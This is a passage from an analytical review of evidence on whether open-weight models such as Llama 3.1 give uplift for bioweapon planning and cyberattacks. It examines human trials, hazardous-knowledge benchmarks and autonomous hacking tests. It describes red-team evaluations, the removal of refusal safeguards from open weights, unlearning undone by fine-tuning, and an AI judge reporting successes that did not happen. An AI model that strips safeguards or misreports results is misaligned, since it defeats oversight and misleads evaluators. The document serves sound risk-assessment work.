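| Time | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | Up to 5 hours | 6 hours |
| Could the model refuse? | Yes | Students' version yes, experts' version no | Not stated |
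| Measured difference | −0.22 on a 9-point scale | +0.88 (experts) and +0.25 (students) for accuracy on a 10-point scale | Unpublished |

The separate results for each model and each type of weapon add less reassurance than they seem to. Each comparison uses only some of the teams, so it has less power than the main one and is even more likely to give a non-significant result when the model does help. Meta's trial also had no expert teams, although experts gained most in OpenAI's trial and a trained biologist with an unrestricted model is one of the more worrying cases.

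### The missing numbers

Meta's paper does not report the number of teams, their scores, the size of the difference, a confidence interval, or whether the teams with Llama scored higher or lower. Meta did state that it ran a preliminary study with a "robust power analysis" to make sure the sample was large enough. But a power analysis depends on an assumed effect size, which Meta did not publish either. Fifteen teams are enough to detect an improvement of 1.6 standard deviations in the plans, while detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation takes 128 teams, or 256 people working in pairs. A trial of either size could truthfully be described as large enough for the effect its designers assumed.

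Meta does not appear to have released the figures later. On the day Meta released Llama 3.1, its *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) repeated the conclusion in slightly different words, again without numbers, saying that the company had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in the ability of malicious actors to plan or carry out attacks. The trial tested only planning, though. "Meaningful" also implies that Meta had some idea of how much uplift would matter, but it did not say how much.

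A year later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, put "None" for Meta in the index in *Human uplift trials* (2025). This is weak evidence, because the institute also put "None" for OpenAI, whose GPT-4 trial had been public for well over a year. The index probably covered only newer models.

It is also unclear whether the Llama models in the trial could refuse harmful requests. *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024), published by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, criticised Meta on this point three days after the release. As far as the group could tell, Meta had tested only the version trained to behave safely, and it found no sign that Meta had run any biological test with the safeguards removed. The group thought this kind of testing was suited to a closed model rather than an open one like Llama 3.1.

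Meta's description leaves it unclear whether the models refused any requests. If they did, the trial has the same weakness as RAND's, perhaps to a greater degree, since teams had six hours rather than seven weeks to find a way round refusals. If Meta used a helpful-only version, as OpenAI did for its experts, the result is much more informative.

The trial deserves some weight, but not much. The tools were realistic and the comparison group was appropriate, and if Llama 3.1 had turned untrained people into competent planners, Meta's experts would very likely have noticed. The published account cannot show whether the model gave untrained people moderate help.

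### Adding up the null results

Peppin and colleagues reviewed this literature at the end of 2024 and concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out a biological attack, compared with having the internet. They based this partly on the trials and partly on the practical obstacles that remain after planning. They knew of no experiment linking better access to information with success at those later stages, and recommended studying the whole chain of steps instead of testing only a model's knowledge.

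The second part of this argument is stronger than the first. Their table lists three studies with an internet-only comparison: RAND's, OpenAI's, and Anthropic's study of Claude 3, which reported "minor uplift" without giving full details or clearly stating whether it was significant. According to the caption, all three found a non-significant increase in risk, but RAND's teams did slightly worse with a chatbot. The table omits Meta's trial, which was the only one on an open model.

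These small trials would be difficult to combine, although combining trials can sometimes support a firm conclusion because chance errors partly cancel out. The trials used different tasks, scales and kinds of people, and Meta's has no published result. They were also not fully independent, since Gryphon Scientific took part in all three of the studies that Peppin and colleagues compared. The published differences suggest that any help with planning from the models of 2023 was not dramatic. They do not show that there was no help, and the most precise of them, for experts with an unrestricted GPT-4, points to some.

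### From GPT-4 to weaker open models

Because there is so little direct evidence on open models, people often argue that if GPT-4, the best model of 2023, gave little help, weaker open models must have given less. This argument depends on GPT-4 actually having given little help, on the open model being no better than GPT-4 at the relevant tasks, and on its users getting no more help from it than the trial's participants got from GPT-4.

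The argument works fairly well for Llama 2, since even its largest version scored far below GPT-4 on the MMLU exam. Removing its refusals would not give it an advantage over the GPT-4 that OpenAI's experts used, because that version did not refuse either. It is reasonable to conclude that Llama 2 helped biologists less than GPT-4 did. But GPT-4's benefit may have been as large as about 1.9 points, so this alone does not prove that Llama 2's was negligible.

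RAND's trial is a poor starting point for the same argument because one of its chatbots refused so often that its teams largely gave up on it. A weaker model that answers might be more useful than a stronger one that refuses. RAND's results give this worry little support, since the teams with the chatbot that refused less often scored lower, but that difference was well within the range of chance. Marcus raised the same question about open models without safeguards and wrote that the answer was not known.

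By mid-2024 the argument no longer applied to the best open models, because they were no longer weaker than GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B had caught up with GPT-4 on the same exam, and Meta advertised it as the first "frontier-level" open model. OpenAI had tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4 without tools, whereas anyone can connect Llama 3.1 to a search engine and a library of papers, as Meta did.

A model's usefulness to a beginner also does not necessarily rise in step with its exam scores. A model that invents facts may slow a beginner down, as Llama 2 did to the participants in the influenza exercise, and a modest improvement in reliability could make it useful. That improvement would matter most in tasks where one wrong step spoils the rest.

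A later trial still allows an argument from a stronger model to Llama 3.1. Gupta and colleagues tested a frontier model of a later generation and found no material uplift in biological planning by non-experts. Llama 3.1 is less capable, so the same is probably true of it, at least for people with about one college course in biology and by the same strict definition. This reasoning does not apply to experts, whom the trial did not include, or to every kind of weapon, because the same model did give material uplift in the radiological scenarios. Amazon added safeguards before releasing that model more widely.

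OpenAI's researchers found more dangerous material online than they had expected, including detailed methods that took only a quick search to find. This suggests another reason to expect only modest gains from any chatbot. If information is that easy to get, a better source of it adds less, and the main obstacle is more likely to be laboratory skill, which researchers began to test directly in 2025. But on the task that Marcus singled out, only 1 of the 25 experts with the internet alone reached 8 out of 10, so even trained biologists who could search freely had plenty of room to improve.

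## What scores on hazardous-knowledge tests show

A trial with human participants takes weeks and may still be too small to give a clear answer. A multiple-choice exam takes a computer a few hours, and anyone can run it on any model they can download. Researchers have therefore published exam scores for many open models that have never been tested in a trial, but it is hard to tell from these scores how dangerous a model is.

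### The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy

The best-known test of this type is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), released in March 2024. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), academics and consultants wrote its 3,668 questions at a cost of more than $200,000. The test has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, each with four options. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Several people who had worked on the influenza exercise with Llama 2, including Gopal and Esvelt, co-wrote the paper.

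A public exam on how to make weapons would help attackers, so WMDP is a proxy benchmark, which tests less sensitive knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous task. Its questions cover knowledge that is a prerequisite for the dangerous material, closely related to it, or a component of it.

The team then removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers helped check the exam against US export controls. Through this process, the team removed 122 biology questions, which it kept as a private set.

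These precautions were sensible, but they limit what a high score can show. Li and colleagues write that some of the biology topics consist mainly of knowledge that "a low-skilled actor can readily obtain through routine online sources". Even a high score on those questions indicates almost no marginal risk, because the model provides little that a user couldn't find with a search engine.

### What the early open models scored

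An early version of the paper gave scores of 65.5% on biology and 42.9% on cybersecurity for Zephyr-7B, a small chatbot that the company Hugging Face made from a Mistral model. It gave 76.3% and 45.8% for Yi-34B, a larger model from the Chinese company 01.AI. Li and colleagues later revised the exam and published the scores below. The differences are unimportant: biology scores fell by one or two points, and Yi-34B's cybersecurity score rose by about four.

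| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | Biology, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B (open) | 63.7% | 45.8% | 44.0% | 52% |
| Mixtral 8x7B (open) | 74.8% | 55.2% | 52.0% | 66% |
| Yi-34B (open) | 75.3% | 58.6% | 49.7% | 67% |
| GPT-4 (closed) | 82.2% | 64.7% | 55.3% | 76% |

The last column allows for lucky guesses. If a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Solving for *k*, with scores in percent, gives:

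share known = (score − 25) / 75

Corrected for guessing, Yi-34B's early score of 76.3% becomes 51.3/75, or about 68%, and Zephyr-7B's 65.5% becomes 54%. The correction lowers low scores more. Zephyr-7B's 44.0% on cybersecurity corresponds to knowing only about 25% of the answers. The formula still overstates the knowledge of a model that can rule out some of the options. A model that could always eliminate two wrong answers, and knew nothing else, would score 50% and appear to know a third of the material.

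With 1,273 biology questions, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 2.5 points, so GPT-4's seven-point lead is statistically significant, but the half-point gap between Yi-34B and Mixtral is not. Refusals did not affect these scores, because the researchers took whichever of the four letters the model rated most probable as its answer. So by the end of 2023, a downloadable model could correctly answer most of the questions on this exam that GPT-4 could.

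### Small models that outscored experts

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers the open models of late 2024. The lab gave the biology questions to 18 models, including three sizes of Llama 3.1, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in December 2024. It compared them with two human experts, who had up to a week to complete the exam without outside help and averaged 60.5%.

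All 18 models beat the experts. Even Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smallest, scored 73.5%. OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025, scored highest, at 87.7%. For DeepSeek V3, Shanghai AI Lab tested a March 2025 update, not the original December 2024 release.

The expert baseline comes from only two people, and the exam covers so many specialities that much of it falls outside any one expert's field. The result would be strange even with a better baseline, because Zephyr-7B's 63.7% is also above the experts' score, and few people would choose it over a trained biologist as a laboratory adviser. It is more likely that the exam tests broad recall, which language models are very good at, and leaves out most of what makes an expert useful.

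Li and colleagues note that they took many of the biology questions from open-access papers that were probably also in the models' training data, so a model might have memorised an answer without understanding it. They also note that the exam does not test whether a model would give a user the information in a helpful and timely way.

### Why low scores are more informative than high ones

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. They do not treat a high score as proof that a model is dangerous, because the model may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that making a weapon requires.

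This is a reasonable way to read WMDP scores. But the 2024 open models in Shanghai AI Lab's comparison all scored above the expert baseline in biology, so the test could not show that they lacked the relevant knowledge.

Even a low score would be less reassuring for an open model than for a closed one. Li and colleagues built WMDP partly to test "unlearning", training that removes selected knowledge from a model. Their method cut Zephyr-7B's biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and lowered its score on the general MMLU exam by only one point. But after they applied the method to a related Mistral model, further training on cybersecurity texts restored its cybersecurity score. They concluded that unlearning does not reduce the risk from models whose weights are public.

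The researchers used the 122 private questions to check whether WMDP was a good proxy. If removing the sensitive questions had made WMDP unrepresentative, a model's scores on the public and private questions might have differed. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on both sets, and unlearning lowered both scores by a similar amount.

This check supports only the narrow conclusion that knowledge of the public questions goes together with knowledge of more sensitive facts. It used one small model, and with 122 questions the margin of error is about 8 or 9 points. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues cite the check as demonstrating that models with lower scores are "less capable for malicious use". That claim is too strong, because the private set was also multiple-choice and nobody tried to use the answers.

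### The Virology Capabilities Test

A harder kind of exam describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks what to change. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published one such exam, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped develop its 322 questions, which focus on practical laboratory work. Many include images. The designers wanted to test some of the tacit knowledge that WMDP mostly misses.

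In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher explained that in this test a model receives a laboratory scenario and must decide which of several factors are relevant. Blind guessing is much less useful than on WMDP, because with five factors a guesser would get them all right only about 3% of the time (1 in 32). Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. That figure is not comparable with the 60.5% that experts scored on WMDP, and the correction for guessing among four options does not apply to it.

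The experts' low average, about a fifth, is also a poor measure of how many problems virologists can fix in their own laboratories, because the question writers set out to make the test difficult and a virologist at work can repeat the experiment, look at the equipment and ask a colleague. The best models had surpassed human experts at answering difficult written questions about practical virology. AI Safety Newsletter's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* described this less accurately, taking the results to suggest that AI had surpassed experts in practical virology knowledge.

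GPT-4o's VCT result is the most useful one for judging the open models of 2024, because the best of those models roughly matched GPT-4o on general exams. The SecureBio researcher said that GPT-4o matched the median expert. eWeek reported that it beat most virologists, but SecureBio's description is safer to rely on because SecureBio helped build the test. eWeek names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek as the developers of the models compared, but not Meta or Alibaba.

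Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 may also have been near the median expert on the written questions, but they could not have taken the full test because they cannot read images. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in the sciences, describes a comparison of 27 models that used only the text questions and found the same main trends. Comparable scores on general exams are still weak evidence about laboratory troubleshooting, and tests of similar skills suggest that some open models were behind GPT-4o.

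### Open models on laboratory protocols

LAB-Bench, from 2024, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on practical biology research tasks, such as finding results in papers, reading DNA sequences and planning experiments. In its ProtocolQA section, the model must choose how to fix a laboratory procedure that has given a poor result. In BioLP-bench, the model must find a serious mistake planted in a procedure, with no options to choose from. Both use ordinary biology procedures. Shanghai AI Lab gave both tests to the same 18 models, and the table shows a selection.

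| Model | Date of version | ProtocolQA | BioLP-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 79.0% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | July 2024 | 45.4% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (open) | September 2024 | 39.8% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | November 2024 | 54.6% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | December 2024 | 38.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | February 2025 | 73.2% | 30.3% |
| DeepSeek V3, updated (open) | March 2025 | 48.1% | 11.4% |
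| o4-mini (closed) | April 2025 | 64.8% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, updated (open) | May 2025 | 76.9% | 20.9% |

The open models of 2024 scored far below the experts on both ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench. GPT-4o scored higher than the open models on ProtocolQA and in the middle of their range on BioLP-bench. The closed models of early 2025 did much better, and o4-mini beat the experts at finding mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, which had beaten the experts on WMDP by 13 points, scored 19.4% on ProtocolQA and 8.9% on BioLP-bench. Spotting what is wrong with an experiment is evidently a different ability from knowing the facts in a field, and it is probably closer to what a novice would need from a tutor.

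ProtocolQA is a fairly small test, however. The published scores are consistent with a set of 108 questions, which would make the margin of error about 9 points either way. The differences among the open models of 2024 may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between those models and the experts is much too large for chance to explain.

Some LAB-Bench scores are also hard to interpret because the test lets a model answer that it has insufficient information. The smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, outscored the 405-billion-parameter version on five of the six LAB-Bench sections that Shanghai AI Lab used. On questions about finding results in the scientific literature, it scored 35.2% against 18.6%. The small model is very unlikely to have known more biology. The large model probably chose the insufficient-information option when it was unsure, while the small one guessed.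 On BioLP-bench, which has no answer options, the large model scored 12.0% and the small one 2.3%. A novice would be better off with the model that guesses less, even though it scored lower on most of LAB-Bench.

Test conditions can change scores a great deal. Shanghai AI Lab gave the models no tools, but *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, found that access to a searchable library of papers dramatically raised scores on LAB-Bench's literature questions. In every other part of LAB-Bench that it covered, all the models scored below human experts. *LABBench2* (2026) made the test more realistic by replacing many of the multiple-choice questions with open ones and making models find information in files or databases. Their accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on LAB-Bench.

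### Can a score stand in for uplift?

The argument for using exam scores in place of trials is mostly practical. Li and colleagues suggested that models scoring above a set threshold could go on to fuller testing, such as attack exercises with biosecurity experts. Some companies have adopted this kind of screening. xAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists WMDP and BioLP-bench among its tests.

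Li and colleagues also defend testing knowledge against the objection that equipment and materials are the real obstacles to making a weapon. They argue that automated and outsourced laboratory work may weaken those obstacles, that some kinds of knowledge help people get past them, and that knowing about a more dangerous threat could increase the expected damage even if the other obstacles remain. These are good reasons to care about what models know, but they do not provide a way to convert a score into a change in anyone's chance of success.

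Test scores don't convert simply into practical usefulness, partly because an exam averages over many questions, while a practical task may require every answer in a particular set to be right. Suppose a user needs ten facts for a task, takes them all from a model, and cannot tell when it is wrong. If the model is right about each fact 67% of the time, which is Yi-34B's corrected biology score, the user gets all ten right about 2% of the time. This rises to about 6% with GPT-4's score of 76%, and to 35% with a score of 90%. A modest rise in score could therefore make a model much more useful. But if the user can check each fact online, the model's errors matter less, and so does its help, because the user could already have found the facts there.

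Another problem is that hazardous-knowledge scores may mostly measure general ability. The four models in the first table rank in the same order on WMDP biology as on MMLU. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 11 models write instructions for common laboratory techniques and found that scores rose with general reasoning ability. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did best. The exams are therefore fairly reliable for ranking models, but someone who already knew the general scores would have learned little more about how dangerous the models were.

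In cybersecurity, two models with the same scores on knowledge tests differed in their ability to carry out attacks. Shanghai AI Lab gave the models it was testing two security exams, and Llama 3.1 405B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 88.8% on one and 70.1% on the other. The lab then had the models attack vulnerable computers in a controlled environment, with five attempts at each task. Gemini scored 26.7 out of 100 and Llama scored zero. The exams did not measure whatever caused this difference, which the lab thought was partly skill in using software tools. Better scaffolding might raise Llama's score.

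The best evidence in biology comes from the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. By mid-2025 the leading models outscored most experts on VCT, yet novices with language models completed the core tasks no more often than novices with the internet alone. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed an uplift of several percentage points, but it still counts heavily against the idea that a model with expert-level scores gives beginners expert-level ability. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) likewise started *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* from the observation that better benchmark results had left the effect on novices unclear.

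Tests also stop being informative once most models do well on them. Epoch AI notes in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that models quickly reached the top of the publicly described biology benchmarks, including those meant to capture practical laboratory skills. It considers the implications for real risk uncertain because the tests leave out so many complications of laboratory work. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together, in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They found that many tasks no longer distinguished between models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be more relevant to real risks. By 2026, SecureBio was reporting that frontier models had passed its human expert baselines.

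For the open models of 2024, the troubleshooting scores are more useful than the WMDP scores. They suggest that Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, as released, were poor substitutes for an experienced laboratory colleague. The danger also depends on how much someone could improve these models. Alibaba later trained a version of Qwen2.5 to reason step by step, released in March 2025 as QwQ-32B. It scored 57.4% on ProtocolQA, compared with 36.1% for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size, and 21.6% on BioLP-bench, compared with 8.0%. Alibaba had far more expertise and computing power than a typical attacker, and QwQ-32B still scored well below the experts. But anyone could download the Qwen2.5 weights in September 2024, and tests of the ordinary chatbot that month would have missed much of the ability that further training could add.

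## Hacking tests of Llama 3.1 and other open models

Researchers can test hacking ability directly by letting a model try to break into an isolated computer with known weaknesses. Nobody can safely run an equivalent test with a pathogen. Much of the evidence on open models comes from Meta, which built a series of tests called CyberSecEval and published the third version on 23 July 2024, the day it released Llama 3.1. Academic groups also ran tests. In these tests, the best open models of mid-2024 could scan a network for targets and write passable phishing messages, which trick people into giving away secrets or installing malicious software. No open model completed a realistic break-in from start to finish without help.

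### From willingness to ability

The first CyberSecEval, *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), measured how often a model wrote insecure code for an ordinary programmer and how often it agreed to help with a cyberattack, but not whether it could hack. The tests covered seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama (Meta's programming version of Llama 2) and GPT families. To measure how often the models helped with attacks, the researchers sent each one 1,000 requests covering ten categories of attack technique, and other language models judged whether the replies would be useful to an attacker. On average, the models complied with 52% of the requests.

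Llama 2 complied less often than Code Llama, perhaps because Code Llama was better at programming or had received less safety training. Bhatt and colleagues measured how often the models complied, but did not check whether the advice and code could be combined into a complete attack.

A compliance rate also means little for an open-weight model. By April 2024 the average rate had fallen to 28% among a newer set of models, which Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024), in *CyberSecEval 2*, took as a sign that developers were paying more attention to the problem. More frequent refusals help when a company hosts the model on its own servers, but someone with the weights can remove them, as Gopal and colleagues had done with Llama 2.

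CyberSecEval 2 also introduced a test of models' ability to exploit security flaws. Most of its problems were randomly generated programs of about 100 lines, each with a flaw, and the model had to work out an input that would exploit it. Because the programs were new, a model could not pass by remembering published answers. Llama 3 70B, Code Llama 70B and GPT-4 Turbo (a later version of GPT-4) scored highest, but none of them did very well. On problems that involved attacking a database, most models scored zero and GPT-4 Turbo scored 20%.

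Three months later, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* that Llama 3.1 405B had overtaken GPT-4 Turbo on these small programs. They gave its lead as 22% in one place and 23% in another, without explaining whether these were percentage points or a proportion of GPT-4 Turbo's score. They called the result incremental progress rather than a breakthrough, which seems fair, since real software is far longer than 100 lines.

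However, the models had to answer these problems from a prompt alone. Wan and colleagues cite Google's Naptime project, which raised the scores of ChatGPT and Gemini models on the CyberSecEval 2 problems by up to 20 times by adding scaffolding, meaning software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A low score without scaffolding is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot exploit flaws of this kind.

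### An hour without Llama and an hour with it

The most informative part of CyberSecEval 3 is a trial with 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, with experience attacking systems to test them. The other half were new to hacking but had technical backgrounds and could use a Linux command line. Each person spent an hour trying to take control of a practice computer using a search engine. After a short break, they had another hour to attack a different practice computer using both a search engine and Llama 3.1 405B.

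Wan and colleagues describe the model as "unmoderated", so refusals probably had little effect on the results. They also published the kind of figures that Meta left out of its account of the biology trial.

The four phases of an attack were finding the services the target was running, identifying a weakness, using it to get in, and gaining full control. Participants recorded their own progress, and a reviewer corrected these records by reading the commands the participants had typed.

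| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 31 | 31 |
| Phases completed with Llama, compared with the first hour | 22% more (39 against 32) | 6% fewer |
| Average time saved per phase, where people reached the same phase in both hours | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| p-value for the difference in progress | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Thought they learned faster with Llama | 22 | 17 |

Neither difference in progress was statistically significant, and no novice gained full control of a computer in either hour.

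The main flaw in the design is that everyone worked without the model first. The change between the two hours therefore combines two effects:

measured change = effect of the model + effect of going second

The novices completed 7 more phases in the second hour than in the first. The model contributed only 2 of these if an hour of practice added 5, but it contributed 12 phases if tiredness and time pressure reduced the group's total by 5. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have used techniques in the second hour that they learned in the first, but that some may have been rushing because a session had run into their next meeting. One person was reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because the observers might want to see them in full.

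Half of each group started with one computer and half with the other. This stops a difference in difficulty between the two computers from distorting the result, but it does nothing about the order of the hours. The usual remedy is a crossover design, in which half the participants have the model in the first hour and half in the second. For people who have the model first, the effect of going second counts against it, so the average of the two halves leaves only the model's effect:

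½ × [(model + going second) + (model − going second)] = model

Even this works only if people who start with the model do not carry what they learned from it into the hour without it.

The experts' results do not solve the problem, because experts had less to learn from an hour's practice than novices did. The experts completed slightly fewer phases in the second hour, but practice might still have helped the novices.

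The trial was also too small to give a precise answer. The novices completed 71 phases in total, so the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between their completion rates with and without the model is about 2/√71, or 0.24. Together with the p-value of 0.34, this gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of roughly 0.8 to 2.0, though the calculation treats all the phases as independent. The results are thus consistent with novices working anywhere from a fifth more slowly to twice as fast in the second hour. Wan and colleagues also say that the trial could detect only large effects.

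Most novices thought the model had helped them learn faster, but there was almost no correlation between participants' opinions of the model and the time they had saved. The practice computers were among the easiest on Hack The Box, the training site that supplied them. Llama might have been more useful on a harder target, where even experts need to look things up, or less useful because its suggestions would more often have been wrong.

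### Attacks with nobody at the keyboard

Meta then tested whether models could carry out an attack by themselves. The exercise imitated a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. Each model controlled a Linux computer and had to attack a Windows server that Meta had set up with weaknesses. For 100 rounds, a program ran every command the model wrote and sent back the output. Meta made the start easier by giving the models five supposedly leaked logins, one of which was valid.

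Llama 3.1 405B made only 23 of the 85 runs that Wan and colleagues report, according to their appendix. GPT-4 Turbo made 22, and Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2 72B made 20 each.

The models were good at reconnaissance, efficiently finding open ports and running services. They sometimes identified a weakness, but every attempt to exploit one failed, and no model kept access to the target. Llama 3.1 70B completed over half of the challenges that Meta classed as low-sophistication. Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4 Turbo also completed several moderate ones, such as moving files across the network. None of the four models completed a difficult one. Language models graded the tests, and Wan and colleagues found that a model acting as judge sometimes reported successes that had not happened, so these results are more likely to be too high than too low.

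Wan and colleagues concluded that the risk of successful autonomous attacks with Llama 3 was low, and the evidence supports this for the model in the form they tested. Llama 3.1 405B produced no successful exploit in 23 runs. Its true success rate could still be as high as 15%, and an attacker could repeat the attempt thousands of times, but the failures were consistent across all four models.

The larger uncertainty is what a more determined user could do. Meta did no fine-tuning for the task, used only simple scaffolding and did not try the more elaborate prompting techniques common by then. Wan and colleagues accept that people who have deep security knowledge, or who put more time into fine-tuning and agent software, might be more successful. Such people could alter Llama's weights, which they could not have done with GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI examined this possibility for its own open models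 in 2025.

### GPT-4 and the known vulnerabilities

Two academic papers from early 2024 had given a much more alarming picture of closed models. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024) reported that GPT-4 could hack 73% of a set of mock websites, compared with 7% for GPT-3.5 and none for open models. In April the same group published *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), which tested models on 15 flaws in real software that were already public but that some users might not yet have fixed. The group recreated the vulnerable software in isolation and gave each model a description of the flaw, a web browser, web search and a command line.

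| | At least one success in five tries | Success rate per try |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13 of 15 (87%) | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 15 | 0% |
| Eight open models, including Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | 0 of 15 each | 0% |

Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only 1 of the 15 vulnerabilities (7%). It identified the right flaw a third of the time but could rarely exploit it.

Chris Rohlf, a security specialist whom Wan and colleagues thank for feedback on CyberSecEval 3, criticised both papers. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) found that working exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws were already online. Most of these exploits were only a few lines long, and the US government's vulnerability database linked to them. The agent could search the web, so GPT-4 may have just found and run these exploits. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 one flaw's description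 without web access, it failed because the description lacked a necessary detail that the public exploits contained. Fang and colleagues had withheld their prompts for ethical reasons and published neither the agent's code nor its output, so outsiders could not check what the agent had done.

The website study had similar problems. Rohlf (2024) objected in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* that the study made no comparison with the ordinary software that had automated many of these attacks for years. When the study's researchers tried GPT-4 on about 50 real websites, it found one flaw, which exposed no personal information. In their second paper, Fang and colleagues partly addressed the lack of comparison by running two standard scanning tools. These also scored zero, but some of the flaws were of a type that the tools do not cover.

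Rohlf argues convincingly against the claim that GPT-4 could devise its own attacks. There is still a risk, because a program that finds and applies published exploits at scale would be useful to a criminal, and Rohlf agrees that models are good at automating such work.

The criticism makes the result for open models more reassuring, because if the task mostly required looking up a short exploit and running it, the eight open models failed at something fairly easy. Each had 75 tries, so its true success rate with this agent was probably below about 5%. The Llama 2 models were the chat versions, with their refusal training intact, so some of their failures could have been refusals. Fang and colleagues instead had the impression that GPT-3.5 and the open models were much worse than GPT-4 at using tools.

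These tests included neither Llama 3 nor Llama 3.1, and Meta had specifically trained Llama 3.1 to use tools. The zeros are good evidence about Llama 2 and the early Mistral models but very weak evidence about the open models available a few months later.

### Competition puzzles and practice machines

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, August 2024) tested models including the newer Llama ones on 40 tasks from professional "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text. Each model controlled a Linux computer and had one attempt of up to 15 steps at each task. In separate runs, Zhang and colleagues guided the models through a series of smaller questions and recorded the share they got right.

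| Model | Tasks solved alone, out of 40 | Share of smaller questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 7 (17.5%) | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 5 (12.5%) | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus (closed) | 4 (10.0%) | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview (closed) | 4 (10.0%) | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | 3 (7.5%) | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B (open) | 3 (7.5%) | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (closed) | 3 (7.5%) | 11.7% |
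| Llama 3 70B (open) | 2 (5.0%) | 8.2% |

The open models solved fewer tasks than the best closed ones, but with only 40 tasks, a difference of 3 against 7 could easily be chance (p = 0.31). The scores for the smaller questions give a clearer ranking, and Llama 3.1 405B was well behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet there too. Refusals do not explain Llama's lower scores, since only the two Claude models refused any tasks on ethical grounds.

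All eight models were weak in absolute terms. The competitions recorded how long the fastest human team took to solve each task, and the hardest took nearly 25 hours. Working alone, the closed models solved no task that took the fastest team more than 11 minutes, and the open models solved none that took more than 9.

Better software around the model helped a little. *EnIGMA* describes an agent that can use interactive programs such as a debugger, which earlier agents could not. According to the *EnIGMA* results page (2025), this agent raised Llama 3.1 405B's Cybench score from 7.5% to 10%, or from three tasks to four, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 17.5% to 20%. These gains are far smaller than Naptime's twentyfold improvement. Scaffolding can evidently make a large difference on small, self-contained problems, but it did not make Llama 3.1 405B strong on Cybench.

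Llama did better in a test where a researcher carried out its instructions and reported back the results. In *Towards Automated Penetration Testing*, Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) divided attacks on 13 practice machines into 152 tasks. A model usually had five attempts at each task. If they all failed, the researcher supplied the answer and moved on to the next.

| Type of task | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o |
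|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 32 of 72 | 29 of 72 |
| General techniques | 8 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Exploiting a weakness | 17 of 44 | 11 of 44 |
| Gaining greater control | 8 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
| Total | 65 of 152 (43%) | 52 of 152 (34%) |

Isozaki and colleagues adjusted the instructions for Llama after noticing that it gave very short answers and lost track of its tasks, but kept the standard instructions for GPT-4o. This may explain some of Llama's lead. Still, Llama 3.1 405B was at least competitive with a leading closed model at advising a human attacker.

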